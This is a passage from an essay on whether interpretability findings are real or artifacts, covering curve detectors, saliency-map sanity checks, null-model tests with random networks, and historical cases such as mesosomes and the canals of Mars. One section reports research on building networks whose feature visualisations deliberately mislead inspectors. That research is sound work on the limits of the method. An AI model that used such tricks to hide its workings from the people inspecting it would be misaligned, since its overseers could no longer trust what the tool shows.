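No photograph goes into this plot, so the curve can't come from an input image. The network makes the connection in two steps, and Olah and colleagues calculated the plot by multiplying the two sets of weights together, ignoring a simple non-linear function in between. This could misrepresent how strong a connection is, but it's hard to see how it could produce a curve that is rotated to match each neuron. Olah and Jermyn therefore seem justified in saying that something is there, while leaving its interpretation open to argument.

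The interpretation needs more than the plot. Olah and colleagues read the weights as a search for small curves that run along a larger one, but this makes sense only if the earlier neuron detects curves, and the grid itself can't establish that. They therefore offer seven kinds of evidence about what the neurons do:

| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| Images generated to activate a neuron strongly | They reliably show curves |
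| Real images that activate it | The strongest activations come from curves at the expected orientation, and moderate ones from less perfect curves |
| Artificial drawings | Curves near the expected orientation activate it, while straight lines and sharp corners don't do so strongly |
| Rotated images | As one neuron's activation falls, that of the neuron for the next orientation rises |
| Incoming weights | The larger ones fit a method for detecting curves, but many small ones remain unexplained |
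| Outgoing connections | They lead to neurons for circles, spirals and other curved shapes |
| Weights set by hand | A network built from the description behaves much like the original neurons |

Olah and colleagues accept that a neuron could still respond to something else in rare cases. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) looked for such cases in *Curve Detectors*. Many of the images that most strongly activated one neuron, 3b:379, were of clocks, so someone who saw only those images could have called it a clock detector. Nick Cammarata labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly each one activated the neuron. He sampled them from across the range of activations because the strongest examples might have misled him. The images that activated the neuron strongly were reliably curves. But strong activations are rare, and when the team weighted each activation by its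 size and frequency, clear and imperfect curves together accounted for 55% of the total.

The team attributes the rest to labelling errors and noisy images. Visualisations of what excited the neuron revealed faint curves in many images that Cammarata had labelled as unrelated, and the team suggests that the neuron may detect curves better than a person can. This may be true, but it makes the claim that the neuron detects curves harder to refute, because an apparent counterexample can be reinterpreted as a curve that the labeller missed. The artificial drawings avoid this problem because the researchers knew what they had drawn. Some simple curves produced activations up to 24 standard deviations above the neuron's average.

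In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues set weights by hand that should detect curves if their account was right, instead of copying them from the trained network. The resulting neurons responded to artificial curves of various sizes and orientations in roughly the same way as the originals, but coped less well with changes in colour and texture. This is an unusually demanding test of a description, because nobody could have chosen the weights from a vague account. However, it shows only that the proposed method is enough to detect curves. The original network could also rely on something else, perhaps including the many small weights that the account leaves out.

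Researchers might also see curve detectors because they expect to, since these were already known from the visual cortex of animals. This worry applies less to another family of neurons in the same network. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes fifteen neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and a smoother pattern on the other. The researchers had not expected such neurons and found them while working systematically through the early layers, which also makes it less likely that they noticed only a few lucky examples.

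Olah and colleagues wrote that the curve detectors covered every orientation, but the individual neurons left gaps. Neurons that respond to two different orientations partly filled these gaps. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the network and found additional curve features in the gaps. One double-curve neuron split mainly into two single-curve features and a weaker double-curve feature, which shrank further when Gorton increased the penalty on active features. Gorton presents these as examples, not a systematic survey. They suggest that the curves are real but that individual neurons were sometimes the wrong units for describing them.

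Gorton also found that a widely available copy of InceptionV1 differed slightly from the original in one normalisation step, which significantly changed the model's behaviour. No picture would have revealed this artifact. A researcher using that copy could have described a real pattern but attributed it to the wrong network.

### Saliency maps that echo the image

A saliency map can show a very complex pattern, but some of that pattern could come from the photograph rather than the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested how much of it came from the network. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output and working down through the layers, and compared the new maps with the originals. A map that explains what the network learned should change when the trained weights are randomized.

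The simplest method tested uses the *gradient*, which measures how much a small change to each pixel would change the score of the predicted class. The gradient maps changed, as did those from GradCAM, which uses the last convolutional layer. But maps from Guided BackProp, which discards negative values as it works backwards through the network, stayed almost the same, as did those from Guided GradCAM, which combines GradCAM and Guided BackProp.

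Two other methods gave less clear results. One multiplies the gradient by the image, and *integrated gradients* does something similar with gradients averaged over faded copies of the image. In maps of a junco, a small bird, the outline remained visible after the team had randomised several blocks of layers, but the positive and negative values were scrambled. A rank correlation that ignored the signs stayed high, while one that included them fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Whether the maps had changed therefore depended on the choice of measure as well as on visual judgement.

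In a second experiment, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the labels. These networks did no better than chance on new images, since the labels had no connection to the content. The Guided BackProp map still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant, so someone looking only at the map could have taken it for a sensible explanation.

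For the methods that multiply by the image, the cause is easy to see:

map value at a pixel = brightness × gradient

When a saliency map multiplies the gradient by the input, a black background pixel has a value of zero whatever the gradient is, so a digit stands out even if the gradients are random. Other methods can also show edges without training. In a network with one random three-by-three filter, the gradient at a pixel depends on which of the nine neighbouring filter positions are active. In a uniform area, the same positions are active everywhere and the map is flat. At an edge, the active positions change, so the edge shows up. An ordinary edge detector, which uses no trained network, produces very similar pictures.

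Like the smoothed rows of weights in the earlier example, the pixels in these maps are not independent. Thousands of them form the outline of a bird, which would be practically impossible if each were independent noise, but they do so because they share a source in the photograph. Olah and Jermyn therefore use saliency maps as a warning. They ask researchers to consider every object that contributed to an observation, and to find another argument or experiment if one of those objects could explain the pattern.

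Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the randomisation test is itself confounded. If an image contains a single centred object, a correct map should highlight that object, and a map from a random network may highlight it too. The similarity then comes from the choice of images and needn't mean that the saliency method is faulty. Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks where the two maps should differ. In one, each picture combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. After training, Guided BackProp highlighted the espresso, while maps from an untrained network highlighted both.

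The espresso experiment is a good reply to the claim that Guided BackProp never depends on the model, though the evidence is largely example maps compared by eye. It works because the researchers separated the possible sources of the highlighting before looking at the maps. It doesn't make an ordinary saliency map more trustworthy, because when the object is alone in the middle of the picture, the reader still can't tell whether the highlighting comes from what the network learned.

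Passing the test is also easy to overinterpret. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new image classifier, finds that randomisation changes the maps a great deal, and takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. The result shows that the maps depend on the weights, but they could still highlight the wrong regions. Adebayo and colleagues proposed the test to rule methods out.

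### Feature visualisations that mislead

The first kind of evidence for curve detectors was *feature visualisation*, a search for the input that most strongly activates a unit. The program starts from random noise instead of a photograph, so it avoids the main problem with saliency maps, which can simply reproduce features of the photograph they are given. Olah and colleagues argue that the method establishes a causal link, since the program added everything in the picture to increase the unit's activation.

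In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built networks in which feature visualisation shows what a unit responds to in artificial images but not in natural ones. They took a unit that responds to feathers and another that responds to donuts, and added a small classifier that detects whether the input is a natural image. A new output unit copies the feather unit when the image is natural and the donut unit when it is artificial, because the classifier blocks the other signal. Feature visualisation generates artificial images, so it produces a donut for a unit that responds to feathers in real photographs.

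The team did this to every unit in the last layer of InceptionV1. The network's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%, because the added classifier was right more than 99% of the time. In another version, they replaced the donut with a copy of the Mona Lisa written directly into the weights. They also manipulated the visualisations without a classifier. Visualisations usually activate units far more strongly than photographs do, so the team added components that become active only at those higher levels. The visualisations of all 512 units in one layer of another network, ResNet-50, then looked nearly the same, and the network's accuracy did not change.

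Geirhos and colleagues agree that such deliberate manipulation may rarely be plausible, so they also examined ordinary networks. If a visualisation of a "cat" unit explains how the network processes cats, it should activate many of the same units as photographs of cats do. They compared the activations from visualisations and photographs at each layer, taking the similarity between photographs of the same class as the best achievable result. The network processed visualisations along largely different paths from natural images. Geirhos and colleagues still consider the method useful, but conclude that it doesn't explain how networks process natural images.

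This weakens one piece of evidence for the curve detectors but doesn't overturn the case, because the evidence from drawings, real images and weights doesn't depend on feature visualisation. Combining methods would also have exposed the manipulated unit, since the real images that activate it most strongly would show feathers while its visualisation showed a donut.

### Which claims the argument supports

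The Mona Lisa network satisfies both premises of the elimination argument. The picture is too complex to be noise, and it came from the network, because someone had put it in the weights. The conclusion that the network contains this structure is also true. But a researcher who labelled the unit a "Mona Lisa detector" would be wrong about what it does with photographs. Of the five kinds of claim a report can contain, the signal of structure therefore best supports the first, that a pattern exists. A label also needs evidence about the inputs the network normally receives, including inputs that could show the label to be wrong.

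Some labels remain a matter of judgement even when visible structure rules out chance and artifact. In the layer after mixed3b, Cammarata and colleagues found a neuron that seemed to detect upward-facing curves but also responded at two other angles. Real images showed it was responding to the tops of cups and pans seen from the side. They decided that "tilted circle" described it better than "curve", but presented the case as an example of how subjective interpretation can be.

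Visible structure gives little direct support to a claim about causal role. The plot of the weights shows that one neuron can excite another, but not how much the final classification depends on either. The plot is more useful for a claim about mechanism, because the connections it shows are part of what the researcher wants to explain. Olah and colleagues say that someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of changing its weights. Testing that prediction can reveal errors in the explanation that the plot alone would not.

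Showing that a finding generalizes requires evidence from other networks. Olah and colleagues saw curve detectors in several networks, including AlexNet, VGG19 and a ResNet, and in networks trained on photographs of places instead of objects. They called this evidence "anecdotal" because they had not yet compared features and circuits across models carefully enough to know whether the similar-looking neurons were the same.

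## Comparing a finding with what random networks produce

Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead Atlantic salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what emotion each person was feeling (*Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, 2009). They then tested every *voxel*, a small cube of the scanned volume, for a change in signal while the photographs were on display. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 appeared to respond, including a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity.

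The mistake came from running so many tests. Each had a threshold of 0.001, so about eight of the 8,064 voxels should pass by chance. Bennett and colleagues counted only groups of at least three voxels, but this did little to prevent false positives. Neighbouring voxels share noise, partly because the software smooths the image, so false positives also come in groups. When the team corrected for the number of tests, no active voxels remained, even at much looser thresholds.

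Most brain-scan researchers already made such corrections. In the longer journal version of the study, Bennett and colleagues found them in 60% to 75% of the relevant 2008 papers in each of five journals. At one conference poster session, however, only 9 of 42 researchers had used them. According to Live Science's *Dead Salmon 'Responds' to Pictures of People*, Bennett was addressing the minority who did not make them.

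The salmon served as a *null model*, a system that lacks what researchers are looking for and that they analyse in the same way for comparison. The weak point of the elimination argument is that a researcher must think of every other possible source of a pattern, and null models help with this. If her analysis detects social reasoning in a dead fish, she knows that something else can produce the result, even if she doesn't yet know what.

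### Explanations as estimates

In the position paper *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025, revised 2026), Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues argue that interpretability has a similar problem. They cite reports that saliency methods, probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit searches can all produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. These networks have learned nothing, so they are the field's equivalent of the salmon. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat an explanation as an estimate from limited data, compare it with a null model, and state how uncertain it is.

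A researcher who wants to estimate something first has to define it. In this framework, she chooses which questions about the network an explanation should answer, which explanations she will consider, and how to measure a wrong answer. Each candidate explanation then has an error:

error = average, over the questions, of the distance between the network's answer and the explanation's answer

For the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, a question might be how much ablating certain heads reduces the logit difference, and the candidate explanations might be all possible sets of heads. The best explanation is the candidate with the smallest error.

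Méloux and colleagues distinguish four ways this can go wrong. One is *estimation error*, which arises because a researcher can ask only a limited number of questions on a limited number of inputs. For example, researchers score some explanations by how often patching changes the output as predicted, and they typically report a single number. If the prediction holds for 80 of 100 pairs of inputs, the standard error is 4 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be 75% or 85%.

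*Misspecification* means none of the candidates is good enough. A researcher who uses a sparse autoencoder assumes that activations are sums of a few directions. If the network represents a property in some other way, even the best sparse autoencoder will describe it badly, and collecting more data won't help. The warning sign is a large error that remains even with the best candidate.

*Non-identifiability* means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well. For example, if a network has two redundant pathways, a circuit containing either one can pass the same ablation test. Méloux and colleagues consider this the cause of most of the field's problems, and it is why they think interpretability faces a harder problem than the salmon study, where a standard correction was enough.

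The fourth failure is a mismatch between what researchers measure and what they claim, such as when they treat a probe's success as evidence that the network uses the information the probe recovers. Méloux and colleagues cite earlier work in which probes recovered information that a model had carried over from its input but never used.

A researcher can estimate the uncertainty of an explanation by repeating the analysis on resampled inputs or with different random seeds and reporting how much the explanation changes. If several explanations fit, Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting all of them. They exempt exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses. By that standard, a researcher can suggest a descriptive finding without a null model but needs one to present it as a fact about what the network has learned.

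### Findings in networks that have learned nothing

Méloux and colleagues gave random weights to BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through it and averaged the activations over the tokens in each sentence. Several of the *principal components*, the directions in which these averages varied most, correlated with whether the review was favourable. A probe trained on the same activations also predicted the sentiment labels of sentences left out of its training, with what the team calls "nontrivial" accuracy.

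Some of the correlations could be due to chance, like those in the salmon's voxels. Chance can't easily explain the probe's success, because the probe had to predict labels it had not seen. It more likely succeeded because favourable and unfavourable reviews contain different words. Even a BERT with random weights processes the same word consistently, so the averaged activations still carry information about which words were in the sentence.

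Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a much larger comparison with sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. For each size they trained sparse autoencoders at several layers, on 100 million tokens of text, for five versions of the model:

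- the ordinary trained model;
- a model with random weights, drawn to match the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix;
- the same, but with the trained *embeddings* kept (the vectors that represent tokens at the input);
- the model as it was before training began;
- a control, in which the trained model received fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that the same word never looked the same twice.

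The team sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. The language model Llama 3.1 70B wrote a description of each feature from example texts. The team then gave the model other texts with certain tokens marked, and it used its description to judge whether those tokens activated the feature. The score was the probability of ranking a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing would give 0.5.

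At every size, the random models' scores were far closer to the trained model's than to the control's. If the score measured what training had taught the model, the random models should have done about as badly as the control. The random models' scores showed the same pattern when Heap and colleagues repeated part of the work with a billion tokens. The score was also insensitive to the quality of the autoencoder. Very small autoencoders reconstructed the activations of Pythia-1B much worse, but their features scored about the same.

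The features themselves did differ. In a random version of the largest model, a feature in layer 20 was active on the token "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Llama wrongly described it as nouns for people or entities with authority over something. In the trained model, a feature in layer 8 was active in phrases about economic development.

To measure this difference, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens:

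entropy = −Σ *p*(*t*) log₂ *p*(*t*)

Here *p*(*t*) is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token *t*. A feature that responds only to "Stark" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models but stayed low in the random ones. Only the trained model had features that were active on many different tokens and still fitted their descriptions well.

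Heap and colleagues therefore don't conclude that sparse autoencoders fail on trained models. Their result concerns the average score, which is high for simple and abstract features alike. A paper that reports only this average gives readers no evidence that its features came from training.

### The randomisation test

Méloux and colleagues turn the comparison with random networks into a formal test:

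1. Choose a null model, such as the same architecture with new random weights.
2. Choose a score, such as a probe's accuracy on held-out sentences.
3. Run the analysis on the trained network and record its score.
4. Create *B* random networks and run the whole analysis on each, including the training of a new probe.
5. Count the random networks that score at least as high as the trained one. If there are *c* of them, then

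*p* = (1 + *c*) / (*B* + 1)

The extra 1 counts the trained network. If it were no different from the random ones, it would be equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all *B* + 1 networks, so it would come first with probability 1/(*B* + 1). With *B* = 20, the smallest possible *p*-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so the trained network has to beat all 20 random networks to get below the usual threshold of 0.05. If one random network matches it, *p* rises to 2/21, or about 0.095.

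Suppose a probe on a trained network classifies 78% of 1,000 film reviews correctly, where guessing would get 50%. The standard error for guessing is about 1.6 points, so the probe is almost 18 standard errors above chance. The researcher then trains the same kind of probe on 20 random networks, which average 75%, with a best score of 77%. The trained network still scores higher than all 20 (*p* = 0.048), but the average random network achieves 25 of its 28 points above chance, so training added only 3. Someone who reported only the comparison with guessing would attribute all 28 points to training, about nine times what it added.

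In the first version of their paper, Méloux and colleagues trained probes on 1,000 sentences to distinguish favourable from unfavourable reviews. Every layer of trained BERT easily beat guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from 20 random networks. The gap did grow in later layers. The test does not reject every finding, because with probes for parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, the middle layers did beat the random networks, though by much less than they beat a simple baseline.

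A non-significant result from 20 random networks is weak evidence that training added nothing, though, because one random network that scores high by chance is enough to prevent significance. A significant result can also be small, so a reader needs the size of the improvement as well as the *p*-value. In another experiment, Méloux and colleagues tried to predict the latitude and longitude of places from activations in Pythia-160M, and compared the trained model with 100 versions whose embeddings were trained but whose later layers were random. By the final layers, the trained model was ahead by about 25 standard deviations, but the random versions varied very little, and the researchers describe the trained layers as only slightly better.

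Testing each layer separately increases the chance of a false positive, the same problem illustrated by the fMRI study of a dead salmon. BERT's standard version has 12 layers, and a simple correction divides the significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives about 0.004. A comparison with 20 random networks can't produce a p-value that low; a researcher would need at least 239. Alternatively, she can compare the trained network's best layer with the best layer of each random network. This requires only one test, and it accounts for her choice of layer because she chooses the layer the same way in every network.

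### What each null model keeps

Full randomisation removes everything that training did, so a trained network that beats it must have gained something from training, but the test doesn't show what or where. Other null models keep more of the trained network and answer narrower questions:

| Null model | What it keeps | What beating it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | The architecture and the input texts | Training contributed to the result |
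| Random later layers, trained embeddings | Also the learned token vectors | The later layers add something to the embeddings |
| One block of layers reinitialised | The rest of the trained network | What this block learned matters |
| Activations rotated at random | All distances and angles between activations | The result depends on particular neurons |
| An early checkpoint | Whatever the network had learned by then | Later training contributed |
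| Shuffled labels | The trained network and its activations | The activations carry information about the labels |

The geography experiment shows how much the choice of null model matters. A probe on the trained embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. After the embeddings passed through random layers, this fell to about 38%. Because the null model keeps the trained embeddings, their geographical information counts as part of the baseline. But Pythia learned those embeddings in training, so a researcher who wants to know whether the model learned geography should randomise them too. Randomising only the later layers is right for measuring what those layers add.

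Some null models can't test certain findings. Rotating a network's activations, for example, can't test how well a linear probe performs. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, so a new probe with its weights rotated to match gets exactly the same score. Every rotated version ties with the original, so *p* is 1 whatever the network has learned. But rotation is a sensible comparison for a claim that one particular neuron responds to curves, because each axis of the rotated activations mixes many neurons.

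"Random weights" can mean different things. In Heap and colleagues' experiments, models with random weights matched to the trained weights in mean and variance resembled the trained model more closely than Pythia did before training. They suspect this is because training changes the overall size of the weights. A researcher who compared the trained model only with the untrained one could therefore mistake an effect of weight size for something more interesting.

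Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the network alone and randomised parts of the tool. A sparse autoencoder has an *encoder*, which decides when each feature is active, and a *decoder*, which holds the feature's direction. In two of their baselines, they fixed one of these at random values and trained the rest. In the third, the decoder could move, but only within a limited angle of its random starting point. They compared the baselines with fully trained autoencoders, mainly on the language model Gemma-2-2B:

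| Measure | Baseline | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation in the activations reconstructed | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy of automatic descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detection of known concepts from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Targeted edits to the model's knowledge | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The last row is the most surprising, because it involves an intervention. Changing the model through partly random features altered its behaviour about as precisely as changing it through learned features. But the third baseline is less random than it sounds, because its directions could turn by up to about 37 degrees from their starting points (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8). A direction that turns that far can reach a similarity of 0.6 with one that was originally orthogonal to it, so training could still shape the features considerably.

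Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, so they could check whether autoencoders recovered the true ones. In the more realistic version, where some features were much rarer than others, four kinds of autoencoder each reconstructed about 71% of the variation. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. This supports the suspicion that an autoencoder can score well even when most of its features are wrong, at least when the data really are sums of sparse features.

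These comparisons can take a lot of computation. Méloux and colleagues point out that several null models need only one extra pass through the network, or less. But a null model for a sparse autoencoder usually requires training another autoencoder, which took Korznikov and colleagues about 12 hours on a single processor. Training twenty at that rate would take ten days, so researchers who study large models may settle for one or two random comparisons and give up the formal *p*-value.

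### Whether structure in a random network is an artifact

The salmon comparison is inexact because the fish's active voxels were noise, and a second scan would probably have picked out different ones. If Heap and colleagues ran new texts through the random model, the "Stark" feature should still respond to "Stark". A random network processes structured data consistently, so some of the structure that researchers find there is real.

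Heap and colleagues show how this could happen with a simple calculation. Suppose the input to a layer is a sum of a few features:

*x* = *Dz*

The columns of *D* are the features' directions, and *z* lists how strongly each feature is present, with most entries zero. A layer with random weights *W* turns this into

*Wx* = (*WD*)*z*

The same short list *z* still describes the output of a random linear layer, and only the directions have changed. A sparse autoencoder can therefore find features after the layer because they were already in the input. Real networks also contain non-linear steps, so Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through small random networks that included such steps. The outputs were almost as easy to describe with a few features when the inputs lacked this structure as when they had it, which suggests that the architecture can create some of it. Heap and colleagues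 leave open which cause matters more in transformers.

The "Stark" feature accurately describes the random model's activations, and the label "responds to the token 'Stark'" is correct. The feature is an artifact only when someone offers it as evidence of what a model learned, because the text and the architecture were enough to produce it. Comparison with a random network is therefore a strong test of claims about learning but a poor test of whether a pattern exists.

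A finding about a trained network may still be true and important even if it is no stronger than in a random network. Suppose a trained model uses words such as "awful" to classify reviews as favourable or unfavourable. A probe might detect these words just as easily in a random network, since they are in the input either way, but only the trained model would use them to classify the review. To detect that difference, a researcher needs to intervene on the trained model. A random network can't serve as the comparison for this test, because its answers are meaningless even before the intervention.

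## How earlier descriptive sciences told discoveries from artifacts

Biologists can't build a random cell to compare with a real one, so they had to find other ways to tell discoveries from artifacts. Olah and Jermyn defend qualitative work by arguing from the history of science that fields often start out qualitative and become more quantitative as they mature, and that some of the most important discoveries were so striking that they needed no error bars. Their examples include cells, the spectra of stars and superconductivity.

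All of these turned out to be real, but a list of successes can't show how often a striking description is wrong. Some of the examples are also less qualitative than they sound. Heike Kamerlingh Onnes discovered superconductivity in 1911 by measuring the electrical resistance of very cold mercury. At about 4.2 degrees above absolute zero, the resistance suddenly became too low for his instruments to detect, so he didn't need statistics to notice the drop.

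### Hooke's cells

In *Micrographia* (1665), Robert Hooke drew a thin slice of cork under a microscope. The cork consisted of small compartments, which he called cells. Olah and Jermyn argue that the pattern was too structured to be noise and too complex to be an artifact of the microscope. Lens flare, for example, can distort an image but can't produce rows of compartments.

They are right that the cells were real. They also suggest that this qualitative finding took many decades to lead to quantitative tools, such as counting white blood cells, but Hooke counted cells in the same book. He found about 60 in an eighteenth of an inch, or 1,080 to the inch, and calculated that a cubic inch of cork held 1,259,712,000. He did not know what they were, however. He was looking at the walls of dead plant cells, and he thought they were channels for the plant's juices. Matthias Schleiden and Theodor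 Schwann did not propose that plants and animals consist of cells until 1838 and 1839.

Poor instruments explain part of the delay. The philosopher Ian Hacking writes in *Microscopes*, a chapter of a 1983 book, that the technology barely improved after Hooke and that little new knowledge followed the first excitement. A simple lens focuses red and blue light at different points, so a sharp red image comes with a blue smear. Newton had written that correcting this was physically impossible, and few people tried. In 1800 Xavier Bichat, whom many regard as the founder of the study of tissues, banned microscopes from his laboratory because in such poor conditions "each sees in his own way". Hacking considers the ban perfectly sensible for its time. Even in the 1860s, microscopists were seriously debating whether the globules they saw in living material were real or, as turned out to be the case,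 artifacts of the instrument.

The signal-of-structure argument distinguishes Hooke's cells from the globules fairly well. A bad lens blurs a point into a smear, so a round globule has too little structure to rule out the lens as its source. But the argument couldn't explain what cells were, and for more than 170 years Hooke's finding showed only that the pattern existed.

### Spectral lines before Bohr

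Olah and Jermyn write that the discovery of spectral lines "only really became quantitative" when Niels Bohr used them to understand electron orbits. Bohr did this in 1913, about ninety years after physicists began measuring the lines.

William Wollaston noticed dark lines in the spectrum of sunlight in 1802 and took some of them for boundaries between colours. From 1814, Joseph von Fraunhofer recorded more than 500 lines, and in the early 1820s he measured the wavelengths of the main ones. Around 1860, Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen showed that each chemical element has its own pattern of lines. Anders Ångström published precise wavelengths in 1868, and in 1885 Johann Balmer, a Swiss schoolteacher, found a formula for four of the hydrogen lines:

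wavelength = 3645.6 × *m*² / (*m*² − 4)

The wavelength is in ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), and *m* is a whole number from 3 upwards.

| *m* | Ångström's measurement | Balmer's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6562.10 | 6562.08 |
| 4 | 4860.74 | 4860.80 |
| 5 | 4340.1 | 4340.0 |
| 6 | 4101.2 | 4101.3 |

Balmer then calculated a fifth line, at 3969.65 ångströms, and learned from a colleague that astronomers had already measured it and several others that also fitted. He did not know why the formula worked. Bohr's model of the atom gave a reason, and Bohr used it to calculate the formula's constant from Planck's constant and the electron's charge and mass, to within about 6% of the measured value.

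The numbers came before the theory and helped Bohr find it. This counts against the idea that a field must understand something before measuring it. It also partly supports Olah and Jermyn, because Balmer noticed an unexpected pattern and had no hypothesis to test. They accept that such patterns can appear in numbers, and cite *scaling laws*, the clean trends that appear when researchers plot neural networks' performance on logarithmic scales.

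Astronomers sometimes measured a spectral line accurately but gave it the wrong label. In 1868 they saw a yellow line in the Sun's light that matched no known element. They proposed a new one, helium, which William Ramsay found on Earth in 1895. In 1869 they saw an unexplained green line in the Sun's outer atmosphere and proposed "coronium" by the same reasoning. Around 1940, physicists identified its source as iron that had lost 13 of its electrons. Both lines were real, and astronomers couldn't have told from their appearance which label was correct.

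### Mesosomes

To see inside bacteria with an electron microscope, biologists in the 1950s *fixed* them with a chemical such as osmium tetroxide, to preserve their structure, and then cut them into very thin slices. In some species, the slices showed a bag of folded membrane that seemed to grow inwards from the *plasma membrane*, which encloses the cell's contents. Nanninga (2023) recalls in *Molecular Cytology of ‘Little Animals’* that Chapman and Hillier called it a "peripheral body" in 1953, Fitz-James called it a "mesosome" in 1960, and Woutera van Iterson called it a "chondrioid" in 1961 because she thought it was the bacterial equivalent of a mitochondrion.

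Biologists soon used mesosomes to explain how bacteria separate the copies of their DNA. In 1963, Jacob, Brenner and Cuzin proposed that a bacterium's DNA is attached to its membrane, and that growth of the membrane pulls the two copies apart before the cell divides. Mesosomes often appeared to touch the DNA. Antoinette Ryter studied series of slices and developed a model in which the mesosome connects the DNA to the membrane and splits in two, with each half taking one copy.

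Around 1967, Nanninga began studying the same kind of bacterium by *freeze-fracturing*. He froze the cells without chemicals, broke them open in a vacuum and made a metal replica of the broken surface. He found no mesosomes in these cells, but mesosomes appeared when he treated cells with osmium tetroxide before freezing. The two preparations differed only in the chemical treatment, so it was the likely cause.

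Nanninga met disbelief and sometimes open hostility at conferences. He ended his 1971 paper by advising only "some care" in drawing conclusions about mesosomes in fixed cells, which he says was milder than his real opinion. According to Hudson (2003), in *Mesosomes and Scientific Methodology*, microbiologists withdrew the discovery in the late 1970s and early 1980s.

Mesosomes would probably have counted as real under the signal-of-structure argument, because they had a complex shape that noise couldn't produce and they appeared repeatedly (Allchin 2022, *The Very Reproducible (But Illusory) Mesosome*). But the premise that only the bacterium could have produced the structure was false. The membrane belonged to the cell but became folded during preparation. *Loose Morphology and High Dynamism of OSER Structures* suggests how fixation could do this to another kind of membrane. If the chemicals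 draw water out of an enclosed space, the space shrinks while the membrane around it stays the same length, so the membrane has to fold. In that study, the folds appeared repeatedly after chemical fixation but never after freezing.

The theory made the mistake harder to notice. *The Bacterial Nucleoid*, a recollection by one of van Iterson's former students, describes how van Iterson looked at slices of *E. coli*, a species without such mesosomes, and took the threads of DNA she saw running towards the plasma membrane as confirmation of the 1963 model. *The Stack*, a report of a new structure in an Antarctic bacterium, lists rope-like DNA threads and mesosomes as the two most common artifacts of conventional preparation. The mesosomes and the threads seemed to support the model independently, but the preparation may have produced both.

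An artifact can still be informative. *Diaphorin, a Polyketide Produced by a Bacterial Symbiont* reports that mesosome-like structures were frequent in bacteria treated with a toxic compound and inconspicuous in untreated ones. The researchers regard mesosomes as artifacts of fixation, but they take the difference as a sign that the compound had damaged the membranes. The comparison is sound as long as both groups are prepared the same way.

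The word "mesosome" has also been used recently for a structure that may be real. Afonso, Botting and colleagues (2026), in *Ultrastructure Analysis by Cryo-Electron Tomography Revealed Mesosomes in the Gram-negative Delftia acidovorans*, froze whole bacteria without chemical fixation and photographed them from many angles to build three-dimensional images. About 35% of the cells had folds of the inner membrane that resembled mesosomes, mostly near the ends of the cell. The folds appeared in both strains studied and in independent cultures, but this is weak evidence against an artifact, because the old mesosomes appeared consistently too. The absence of chemical fixation is much stronger evidence, because it removes the known cause of the earlier artifacts. The result doesn't show that the mesosomes of the 1960s were real, since those were seen in different bacteria, and the suggestion that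 the folds help the cell take up iron is still untested.

### The canals of Mars

In 1877 the Italian astronomer Giovanni Schiaparelli drew long, thin lines on his maps of Mars and called them *canali*, or channels. From 1894, the American astronomer Percival Lowell mapped hundreds more. He argued that the lines were too straight and too regularly arranged to be natural, so intelligent beings must have built them. Several other observers also saw lines.

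The canals that Lowell and others reported on Mars were an illusion. Mars looks small and blurred through a telescope, and the eye tends to join faint, separate marks into lines. In 1903, Edward Maunder and J. E. Evans asked schoolboys to copy pictures of Mars that contained no canals. Some boys who sat where they could barely make out the small details drew lines anyway. The pictures served as a null model, but the result showed only that people can see canals that aren't there, not that Lowell had. Better evidence came in 1909, when Eugène Antoniadi used one of the largest telescopes in Europe and saw irregular patches where others had drawn lines. Spacecraft photographs later confirmed that there were no canals.

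Many observers agreed that they saw Martian canals and bacterial mesosomes, but the two artifacts arose in different ways. Preparation had created the mesosomes before the specimen reached the microscope, so anyone could photograph them. The canals depended on the observer's eyes, and adding observers was a poor check because people's eyes make similar mistakes. A researcher who labels a feature after reading twenty text snippets is closer to Lowell's position, since the snippets are real but the researcher may have imagined the connection between them.

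### Agreement between independent methods

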